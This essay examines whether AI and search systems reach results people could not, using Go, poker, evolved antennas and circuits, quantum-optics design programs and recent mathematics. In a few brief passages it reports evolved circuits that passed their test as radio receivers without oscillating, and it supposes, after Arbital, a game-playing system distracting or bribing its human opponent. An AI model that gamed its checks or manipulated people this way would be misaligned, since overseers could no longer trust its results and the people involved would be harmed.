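Most people have never seen an option as good as the best of a million, so they have had little chance to learn what such options look like.

But people don't choose designs at random. If an expert's designs scored 3 on average, with the same spread, the best of a hundred would score about 5.5, higher than the best of a million random designs. Something similar happened in Acuña and Parada's experiment, where a person found the shortest tour in far fewer attempts than a program that made random changes.

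Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning build on earlier successes instead of drawing blindly. Suppose that a random change to a design lowers its score by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Most changes do harm, but the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average change, so it raises the score by about 0.75. Ten rounds of 100 changes, each starting from the best design so far, would lift an average design to about 7.5. That takes a thousand attempts, while a blind search would need tens of trillions of draws to expect a design that good. The example is generous because it assumes that improvements stay equally easy to find, and in most real problems they become scarcer.

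Selection produces unfamiliar options when there are many different ways to score well and people know only a few of them. Otherwise, even an option with a very high score can be familiar. The tallest of a million people will be taller than anyone most of us have met, but is still easy to picture.

Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment in which Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small robots that had to drive towards a lamp. Each robot had two wheels and two light sensors. A well-known design connects each sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, so that the robot keeps turning towards the light. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether evolution would find this design. Many of their robots instead reached the lamp by spinning in lopsided circles, and some backed into it.

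The two researchers analysed the search space and found that an enormous number of settings produced spinning, while the textbook design worked only within a narrow range. Spinning also worked better at high motor speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots. The textbook design is easy for a person to explain, but this did not help a random search find it.

### Optimisation power in bits

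In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a way to measure how small a target a search has hit. If f is the fraction of all options that are at least as good as the one the search found, its optimisation power in bits is

log₂(1/f).

Each extra bit of optimisation halves the fraction of options that are at least as good as the one chosen. Finding an option in the top thousandth takes about 10 bits, and finding one in the top millionth takes about 20. Keeping the best of N random draws achieves roughly log₂N bits, so each further bit requires twice as many draws.

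The shortest tour of 20 cities is one of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours, so finding it counts as 56 bits of optimisation. Yet a computer can find it by routine adding and comparing. A high bit count is therefore poor evidence that a result needed a new idea. Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from how impressive a solution looks to people. We give little credit for solutions we find obvious, even when a chimpanzee would struggle to find them.

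One commenter on the post complains that the formula ignores the number of attempts. It measures only the quality of the result, so Acuña and Parada's participant and the slower program get the same number of bits for finding the same tour.

The number of bits also depends on what we compare the result with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposed measures, includes a default distribution of outcomes, such as what we would expect if we did nothing. For judging whether people could have found a result, a better comparison is what skilled people would produce. If one in eight tours drawn by practised people were the shortest, finding it would score 3 bits instead of 56. A result that scored highly on both comparisons would be much better evidence that the search had gone beyond human ability. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate either figure for most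 real problems.

### Where people look

People usually begin a search near something they already know. Antenna design software encouraged this. According to *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003), programs that helped engineers improve an antenna needed a first guess close to the final design. An evolutionary search can start without such a guess.

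The mission had three small satellites, each with room for antennas up to about 15 centimetres wide and tall. A contractor used conventional methods to design an antenna shaped as a helix of four wires. Working separately, Lohn and colleagues evolved short programs of commands such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle". Each program built one arm, and the computer copied that arm to make an antenna with four. A simulator tested every design several times, adding small random errors to imitate imperfect manufacturing, and kept the worst score.

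The resulting antenna had crooked, branching arms. The team reported that it met all the mission's performance requirements, and that the contractor's antenna missed one but was good enough for the mission's managers. Lohn and colleagues thought expert designers would probably not have produced such an "organic-looking" structure.

That antenna never flew. The satellites' planned orbit changed while engineers were testing the first evolved antennas for flight, according to a NASA document, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, report that they adjusted the fitness function and evolved a new set of antennas in less than a month. One of the new designs was launched on all three satellites on 22 March 2006 and became the first computer-evolved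 hardware in space.

The project supports both sides of the debate. The first evolved antenna took an estimated three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's, so it saved time on a job people were already doing. But nobody had drawn its shape beforehand. The claim that experts would not have found that shape is a cautious one, made by the people who evolved the antenna. They also used their own experience to decide that it should have four identical arms, so human judgement shaped the search from the start.

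Habit can also make people reject an option they know about. In the board game Diplomacy, players command the European powers before the First World War. Diplodocus, Meta's 2022 program, plays a version without negotiation. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power, although players traditionally rely on its army. Fleets are little use for defence, so the plan depended on France not attacking. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could no longer build new units. It later recaptured the territory and finished in a very strong position.

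Zijlstra calls committing everything to an early alliance "an approach humans get trained out of". Players learn to wait and see who is friendly, which gives steadier results. He suspects he would do better on average by copying the program's German opening, but he dislikes the thought of ruining a game he could otherwise have played well. Dharna and colleagues attribute the difference to what humans and the program are trying to achieve. Suppose one opening always earns 40 points, while another earns 100 half the time and nothing the other half. Reinforcement learning favours the second, which averages 50, but a cautious person may well choose the first. This is one expert's account, but it suggests that some surprising strategies come from a greater willingness to take risks and don't require a deeper understanding of the game.

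### Rich domains and small ones

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls a system cognitively uncontainable in a particular domain when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. For example, a beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't knock the board over.

The condition is strong when the system uses facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its solution even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could understand running cold river water over its surfaces, but wouldn't have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

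Noughts and crosses is the standard example of a domain with no unforeseen results. Only 5,478 positions can arise in play, and a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a domain "rich" when extra computing power keeps producing better solutions. Noughts and crosses isn't rich, because a person can explore all of it. Guessing a long random password isn't rich either, because only one guess succeeds and the wrong guesses give no hint about the right one.

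Whether a program's moves can surprise someone depends on the person as well as the game. Since 2007 a program has been able to play checkers without making a losing mistake, but its moves can still surprise people because checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many for anyone to memorise. It also depends on what counts as part of the game. Arbital points out that noughts and crosses against a human opponent becomes a much richer problem if the system can distract or bribe them.

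Physical hardware can offer many possibilities even to a simple search. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. Engineers normally set that rate with a capacitor and a resistor, but Layzell wanted to avoid capacitors. He supplied ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, and a computer built and tested each candidate as a real circuit. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

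Layzell had set out to evolve oscillators, and ten of the 20 runs produced ones within 1% of the target of 25,000 cycles a second. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had apparently become radio receivers, amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second that each test lasted, so the circuits passed.

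Swapping the transistors in the successful oscillators for supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer would have had to think of including radio waves. But a circuit that depends on the room it evolved in may be useless anywhere else.

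Nobody would call Layzell's search more intelligent than an electrical engineer. Yudkowsky accepts that most stories of surprising algorithms likewise involve systems that are less capable than people overall, but he thinks these systems search places that people find difficult to search. Vinge's principle applies to opponents who are better than us, so it explains only some of the surprises.

### Two collections of surprises

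Most of the evidence for the argument is individual cases like these. Lehman and colleagues gathered theirs by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. In one case, engineers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they had a program search for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the program found that it could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

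Dharna and colleagues published their sequel in August 2026. It extends the collection to other kinds of machine learning and contains 26 first-hand accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the rest come from interviews and published papers, including the story of AlphaGo. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or threaten someone. In nearly all cases, the surprise occurred while the researchers were trying to do something else.

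Dharna and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning "does not merely reproduce known play more efficiently" but can create new knowledge, which challenges the view that AI only speeds up human work. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution and may be universal in complex evolving systems.

One well-documented case refutes the claim that machines never do anything their makers didn't foresee, but showing that surprises are common takes much more evidence. Lehman and colleagues describe their selection as "greatest hits", and researchers were unlikely to submit stories about experiments that went as expected. If a field ran 10,000 experiments and only 1% surprised anyone, that would still produce 100 stories, more than the 90 they received. The two collections are also not fully independent, because Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both.

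Lehman and colleagues suggest that a survey could measure how often researchers are surprised. They add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although new simulations still surprise them. Experts may therefore be surprised less often than the stories suggest.

Repeated runs of the same experiment give firmer numbers. Richard Lenski and colleagues, whose work appears in the 2018 collection, let populations of small self-copying programs evolve and rewarded them for performing logical operations. The hardest was checking whether two numbers were equal. About half of the populations evolved a way to do it, each different from the others. The solutions used 17 to 43 instructions, and in two cases an earlier change on the path to success had halved the program's fitness. The route was as unpredictable as the argument implies, but success was also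 uncertain, so people may be unable to predict whether a weak optimiser will reach a goal or how it will do so.

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) measures how often AI models compose chess puzzles with counter-intuitive solutions. The researchers used statistics from a chess engine to estimate how counter-intuitive each solution was. A model trained only on existing puzzles produced counter-intuitive ones 0.22% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded counter-intuitive solutions, along with qualities such as variety and realism, raised the rate to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% in an existing collection of puzzles.

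Human experts also rated the new puzzles as more creative and counter-intuitive than composed puzzles from books. However, the researchers rewarded surprise directly, and most optimisers have some other objective, so the elevenfold increase doesn't show how often surprises happen by accident. It does suggest that how often they happen depends heavily on how people train a system and what they reward.

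## Games and physics experiments: could people have found the same solutions?

Even when an AI system's result surprises everyone, people might have reached it on their own a few years later. Whether they would have depends on what kind of advantage the system has over them.

### Speed and quality

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in what ways a machine could be more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes a speed superintelligence as a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than people at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals, such as chimpanzees, which could not learn algebra even in a thousand years.

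Each kind is better suited to some tasks than to others, and Bostrom calls this its direct reach. But a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one, and a better mind could design a faster one. He concludes that they have the same indirect reach, meaning that they could eventually achieve the same things by such routes.

"Could people ever have found it?" is a poor question, because people built AlphaGo and so indirectly found Move 37 themselves. The same would be true of anything AI ever does. The definitions used so far avoid this problem. A speed-up requires similar means, which rules out building a machine to find the result, and "human-reachable" always means reachable within a limit on time and effort.

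Once there is a limit, the difference between speed and quality becomes a matter of degree. Suppose a research community has a 5% chance of finding a solution in each year it works on a problem. Its chance of success over a century is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, so a machine that finds the solution this week has saved time. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, a century of work succeeds only about 1% of the time, and for practical purposes the machine has done something people could not. The yearly chance is hard to estimate because there is usually only one history of work on a problem to examine.

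Occasionally we can compare an AI system's answer with one that people reached independently, though in most cases we can't. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* describes how José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, tested Google's AI co-scientist. They asked it how a type of virus spreads its genetic information, a question they had already answered in the laboratory but not yet published. The system gave them their own hypothesis, along with several weaker ideas. This was clearly a speed-up, because people had already found the same answer without the system.

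### Unlikely moves in Go

AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games on an internet Go server, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Google used the predictions of human moves to estimate that a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37.

David Silver, who led the project, explains the move in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing one. Players learn to make it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. Staff in DeepMind's London office spent an hour or two discussing what the move might be for. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where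 it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

The one-in-10,000 estimate applies to a single choice in a single position. If 10,000 similar players had each faced that position, there is about a 63% chance that at least one would have played the move. That many players will never face the same position, and someone who tried the move and lost might have blamed the move. But Google reported the same estimate from the program for Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. Lee found that strong move under match conditions, so a low estimate doesn't show that a move is beyond human players.

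A later program, AlphaGo Zero, allows a better comparison because it learned without any human games. According to Silver, it found all the joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, in 40 days of playing against itself. It then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that people didn't know, which top players now study and use. Google DeepMind (2017) described the program as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* quotes its developers as reporting "non-standard strategies beyond the scope of traditional Go knowledge".

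When AlphaGo Zero rediscovered openings that people already knew, it was doing human work faster. The new openings are harder to classify. The same training produced both kinds, so human players might eventually have found the new ones too. But people had been playing Go for a very long time and were still using the openings that AlphaGo Zero abandoned within 40 days.

A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues cite, offers some evidence on this point. It covers more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's own choice. They also recorded which moves were novel, meaning that the moves had not appeared in earlier games. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made significantly better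 decisions, and novel moves became more common and more strongly associated with good decisions.

The study suggests that professionals had a low chance of finding these ideas by themselves in any given year, since otherwise the timing would be quite a coincidence. It also shows that they could play better once they had seen the programs' games. However, a program graded the moves, so part of the improvement may be players learning to agree with programs. The comparison also has no control group of professionals who went without the programs.

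Hassabis thinks Move 37 gave a glimpse of AI's potential for original thinking, but that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go.

### Enormous bets in poker

The professionals who played poker against Libratus in 2017 had unusually good information about it. Noam Brown, who led its development, told an interviewer that his team gave them a record each evening of every hand the program had held that day. In an ordinary game, a player might see a third of the hands that reach a showdown. The professionals still lost, by a margin that people in the poker world had thought impossible.

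The basic reason for making an enormous bet takes only a little algebra. Suppose the pot contains P dollars and a player bets B. The bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or nothing, and the opponent holds a middling hand that beats only a bluff. Calling the bet loses B against the strong hand and wins P + B against the bluff. The opponent therefore breaks even by calling when the share of bluffs among the bets is

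B / (P + 2B).

When a player bets the size of the pot, one third of those bets can be bluffs without giving the opponent a profitable call. That is one bluff for every two strong hands. With a bet of $10,000 into a pot of $200, the share rises to 49.5%, or almost one bluff for every strong hand, which is nearly twice as many.

Any professional could have followed this calculation, so people could have found the general idea themselves, although strong players had dismissed it. The full game is much harder because hands are rarely so clear-cut and the betting continues over several rounds, so players still have to work out which hands to bet this way and when. Brown says that enormous bets have become much more popular at high stakes and that professionals now train with poker programs. They could adopt the idea by watching Libratus, but they still rely on machines to work out those choices.

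### A design that four physicists missed

People discussing whether MELVIN was creative often confuse two of its designs. One solved the problem that Krenn's group had failed to solve at the blackboard, and the other was the two-crystal design that Krenn took for a bug. Physicists have disagreed about the blackboard problem in particular.

The group wanted three photons in a superposition of 000, 111 and 222, so that their values would always match. Each digit is one photon's value, which stands for the amount of twist in its light wave. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes how the program MELVIN looked for a way to produce this and related states. MELVIN placed optical parts at random on six possible light paths, which allowed about 10¹⁵ arrangements. It then used algebra to calculate the resulting state exactly and checked it against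 criteria that the physicists had set. If a design passed, the program removed its unnecessary parts and reported it.

The design begins with two crystals. Each makes a pair of photons whose values match in one of three ways, giving nine combinations. A device that sorts odd values from even ones removes every combination in which one pair is odd and the other even, leaving five. The last steps shift the value of one photon, merge its path with another's and detect it in a way that hides which crystal it came from. The other three photons are then in the required state.

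*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that the original search took about five hours on one core of an ordinary processor. Building the experiment took more than three years, but the design worked. *Twisted Photons* (2017) reports that the measured state matched the ideal one with a fidelity of 75.2%, above the two-thirds maximum for less fully entangled states.

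Krenn told Quanta Magazine that his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, thought some bias had kept the group from finding the design, because the state they wanted was symmetric and the design was not. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment and is now a professor at Tampere University, thought MELVIN's advantage was mostly speed. He felt that the group "could have come up with it as well", although he admitted that they hadn't.

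MELVIN's other results support Zeilinger. In about 150 hours, the program found 51 designs for different entangled states, and 50 of them left one of the four photon paths completely unmixed with the others. This asymmetry helps exclude unwanted events in which one crystal makes both photon pairs and the other makes none. The experiment counts an event only if each of the four detectors receives a photon. If the crystal that feeds the unmixed path makes both pairs, two photons go down that path and only two are left for the other three detectors. If the other crystal makes both pairs, the unmixed path gets none. The experiment doesn't count the event in either case. A physicist who tried only symmetric layouts would never have found these designs, however long they worked.

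Krenn's account of the early work fits Fickler's reading better. In 2016 he told APS Physics (*Computer Chooses Quantum Experiments*) that he had realised he was just guessing and that a computer could guess much faster. The parts were also familiar. Other physicists had invented the device that sorts odd from even values, and including it in MELVIN's toolbox made the search about 25 times faster, so it took five hours instead of roughly five days.

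The two readings are compatible, because bias lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds, while speed increases the number of attempts. By 2016, MELVIN had examined 100 million experiments. If a physicist needed an hour to work out each one by hand, ten physicists working 2,000 hours a year would need 5,000 years to examine as many. People can try so few designs that their choice of designs matters a great deal, and a slight preference for symmetry could delay them by years.

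Someone could have tested the two explanations by giving the problem to physicists who had not seen the answer, letting some work for longer and telling others to try asymmetric layouts. Nobody seems to have done so. Fickler's reading still seems more likely for this design, because four people had been trying for only a few months, they knew all the parts, and a one-sentence hint might have been enough for them to find it.

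MELVIN could also store useful arrangements in memory and reuse them as single parts. Krenn and colleagues measured how much this helped on another task, finding devices that turn each state in a set into the next and the last back into the first. Without the memory, the program found no device for a cycle of eight states in 250 hours. With it, all ten runs found one, taking about three and a half hours on average. A long search may therefore fail mainly because of its method, and the same searcher might succeed with a better one.

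Outside physicists were divided at the time. Nicolas Gisin of the University of Geneva called the paper original and unusual, but expected automation to add to human work without replacing it. Seth Lloyd told Scientific American that he didn't find MELVIN groundbreaking, and compared it to the simulations scientists have long used to predict the properties of drugs before making them.

### Ten dimensions from two crystals

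The design that Krenn took for a bug concerned the separate question of how much entanglement two crystals could produce. Krenn explained his expectation to Dharna and colleagues by comparing a photon's possible states to colours. A pair entangled in three dimensions can be both red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so he assumed that nine dimensions was the limit, but MELVIN found a state with ten.

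The limit of nine depended on each crystal producing one pair of photons, which Krenn had assumed without noticing. In MELVIN's design, the four photons were in a superposition of all coming from the first crystal and all coming from the second. The crystal they came from gave them an additional way to be entangled.

After days of discussion with Zeilinger, Krenn traced the method to the 1991 experiment, in which Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel overlapped the paths of photons from two crystals so perfectly that no information existed about which crystal had produced them. Zeilinger had helped carry out a closely related experiment in 1994. Krenn was surprised partly because he hadn't known about the 1991 work and partly because the design included something new.

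The 2015 paper already included a ten-dimensional design, apparently the same one. It mentioned the 1991 effect only as something the program might explore in future, which suggests that the physicists published the design before they fully understood it. Krenn was puzzled in early 2016, according to Scientific American.

Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016), in *Entanglement by Path Identity*, then generalised the technique by hand. One of their examples uses four crystals and four detectors, a, b, c and d:

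| Crystal | Sends one photon each to | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | Horizontal |
| 2 | b and d | Horizontal |
| 3 | a and b | Vertical |
| 4 | c and d | Vertical |

The physicists set the laser so that they can ignore events with more than two pairs of photons. All four detectors click together only if crystals 1 and 2 both produce a pair or crystals 3 and 4 both do. Any other combination leaves at least one detector without a photon. Crystals 1 and 3, for example, send two photons to a and none to d. When all four detectors click, the photons are therefore either all horizontal or all vertical. Nothing records which two crystals produced them, so they are in an entangled superposition of both possibilities, even though no single crystal made entangled photons.

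Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that nobody had connected Mandel's technique with entanglement before, but a review he later wrote with Zeilinger and others gives a slightly different account. *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (Hochrainer, Lahiri and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 1992 the physicist Lucien Hardy proposed using the technique to entangle two photons. Another group built such a source in 1995, and laboratories still use the design. MELVIN's contribution was to extend the technique to more photons and more dimensions, which took 25 years according to the review.

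Nora Tischler, then a doctoral student working with Zeilinger on something else, told Scientific American that the experiment wouldn't exist if an algorithm hadn't discovered it. Physicists had used the simplest version of the technique for 25 years without extending it, which seems to support her claim.

But physicists did not work steadily on these effects for those 25 years. Research almost stopped around 2000, according to Hochrainer and colleagues, and revived in 2014, when physicists used the technique to take an image of an object with light that had never touched it. Zeilinger and Radek Lapkiewicz co-wrote both that work and the first paper on MELVIN. So while the program was running, people in the same group were thinking hard about the same effect, and some of them also worked on entanglement in many dimensions. They might well have connected the two within a few years. Of MELVIN's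 two designs, this is still the one people were more likely to have missed, but the 25-year gap makes that case look stronger than it is.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

Krenn later worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on a much larger problem, designing gravitational-wave detectors. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected these waves in 2015, sends laser beams back and forth along two arms four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Adhikari had led the team that optimised LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s.

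Their program, Urania, searches differently from MELVIN, which could only swap whole parts and try again. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* explains that the researchers turned the choice of layout and settings into a single continuous problem. One way to do this is to treat a mirror that reflects nothing as no mirror at all. A program can then add or remove parts gradually, and after each small change it can calculate which direction improves the detector.

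After about two years of developing and running such algorithms, the team had dozens of designs that seemed better than the best human plans for the next generation of detectors. They published 50 of them in a "Detector Zoo". The institute says the designs could extend the range of detectable signals more than tenfold. The program also rediscovered many techniques that physicists already used, much as AlphaGo Zero had rediscovered the old corner openings.

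One design adds a three-kilometre ring in which light from the main part of the detector circulates before reaching the sensor. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that the team needed months to understand why this helped. They concluded that the design probably used theoretical principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the program found.

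A detector with a range 10% to 15% longer in every direction should pick up roughly a third to a half more events, because the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of its range. These figures come from calculations, though, and a real detector might not perform as well.

Aephraim Steinberg, the physicist who had praised MELVIN, argued that thousands of people had thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years, so anything new from the program is something all of them failed to do. That is much more effort than Krenn's group spent at the blackboard, and it is strong evidence that people would not have found the ring soon. But most of those people weren't free to search as widely as Urania did, because they had to design something that a funding agency would pay for and that engineers could build with the technology of the time. Adhikari said that if his students had brought him the design,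 he would have told them it was ridiculous, so a student at LIGO might have had the idea and dropped it.

The Russian theory complicates the case further, because people had already supplied the principle that the program's layout used. Krenn's group also used another program, PyTheus, to look for a way of entangling particles that had never met. Its design looked nothing like the one Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed in 1993, and Krenn was convinced it must be wrong. The design turned out to be simpler than the original, and it used ideas from a separate field, the study of interference among several photons. A team in China built it in 2024, and it worked. In both cases the ideas already existed, but nobody had applied them to the problem.

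### Understanding a solution afterwards

Physicists have explained many of these designs, but that doesn't show they could have found them, because recognising a good answer is usually much easier than producing one. Fickler's confidence may rest partly on these explanations.

If people can understand a solution, it isn't beyond them in the way that algebra is beyond a chimpanzee. Understanding it also changes what they can find next. Once Krenn and his colleagues understood the ten-dimensional design, they could generalise it immediately without using the program. They also counted the ways of combining the photon sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of number sequences and found them listed under graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. If each detector is a point and each crystal a line, working out when all the detectors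 click means finding sets of lines that touch every point exactly once. Physicists have since used this connection to predict new kinds of interference, and several groups have observed some of them. People made those discoveries with their own methods, but might not have started without MELVIN.

How easily people can understand a solution depends partly on the kind of search that produced it. MELVIN combined whole parts. Krenn and colleagues explain that its states usually have only a few terms, with probabilities that are simple fractions, so a person can often work out the principle. But Krenn said in 2016 that he still found the designs hard to grasp intuitively. Terry Rudolph, a physicist at Imperial College London, expected people to understand few solutions beyond the simplest combinations of parts. Urania's first designs were so complicated that Adhikari said they looked like "alien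 things", and the team had to find ways to simplify them.

Newer methods automate more of the explaining. *Meta-designing quantum experiments with language models* (2026), a paper by Krenn's group, describes how language models can write short programs that generate designs for a whole family of quantum states. A person can read the program and see the general rule. With MELVIN, people had to find that rule themselves. AlphaGalileo announced the paper in *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*.

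The explained cases may also make machine solutions look closer to human ideas than they usually are. Physicists could explain MELVIN's ten-dimensional state because of a 1991 experiment, and LIGO's extra ring because of the Russian theory. Designs without such precedents are harder to explain, so they are less likely to become well known. The Max Planck Institute says many of the tricks in Urania's designs are still completely alien to the researchers. Until someone understands how those designs work, nobody can say how close people had come to the same ideas.

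## Mathematics: surprising answers, surprising proofs and faster proofs

As with MELVIN's designs in physics, nobody can rerun history to see whether people would have found a mathematical result themselves. But mathematicians keep better records than physicists of what they expected. A conjecture is a statement they believe but have not yet proved, so it records their prediction before the answer is known. Years of published attempts at a famous conjecture also show which methods people were trying.

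Computers can also check the answers. Most of the proofs below exist in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

An AI system may prove something that mathematicians thought was false. It may also prove something they already believed, either with a new method or by finishing a plan that people were already following. Only finishing an existing plan is close to doing human work faster.

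### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in all. The exponent of matrix multiplication is roughly the smallest power of n that gives enough steps to multiply very large matrices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that it can't be below 2 because any method has to write out n² entries.

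People assumed for centuries that multiplying two n-by-n matrices required about n³ multiplications, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices need eight multiplications, but found a way to use seven. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix of smaller blocks, so with Strassen's method, doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. This lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.81.

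Decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.3713. In August 2026 *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still gave 2 as the conjectured value. That October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The table ignores constant factors, which can matter a lot in practice.

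| Exponent | Where it comes from | Steps for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Standard method | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
| 2.3713 | Best method before October 2026 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's method | 1 billion |
| 2 | What many researchers expected to be possible | 100 million |

The faster method lowered the exponent, as everyone expected. The proof that it can go no lower was unexpected, because nobody had previously shown that any exponent above 2 was necessary. A great many mathematicians had wrongly guessed that the exponent could reach 2, but they had no proof of this, so the error was not in their reasoning.

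The faster method can't have been a refinement of the laser method, the usual technique. *Matrix Multiplication* cites work from 2015 showing that even broad generalisations of the laser method cannot get the exponent below about 2.3078. Outside researchers have since re-proved OpenAI's faster method, but unlike Strassen's successors, they already knew that 2.25 was possible.

### Points one unit apart

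In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives almost 2n pairs. A large grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives almost 6n pairs, because a point has neighbours one unit away in 12 directions (25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4²).

Still finer grids use numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that power once n is large enough.

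OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The company said mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*). The model found arrangements that beat the expected exponent by 0.014, according to Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't*. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, including the Fields medallist Tim Gowers.

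The extra factor of n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until there are about 3 × 10²¹ points. But Erdős conjectured that no fixed gain in the exponent was possible, however small, so the answer went against expectation as clearly as a large gain would have.

The proof uses existing tools from algebraic number theory, a field that Live in the Future describes as unfamiliar to most of the mathematicians who had worked on the problem. The problem already had some connection to number theory, since Erdős's own grids relied on a fact about sums of squares. Mathematicians may have missed the answer partly because they believed the conjecture, and people who are sure a statement is true usually spend more time trying to prove it than looking for a counterexample.

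### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the hypothesis puts all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. This would give the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, such errors grow only a little faster than the square root of the number you count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

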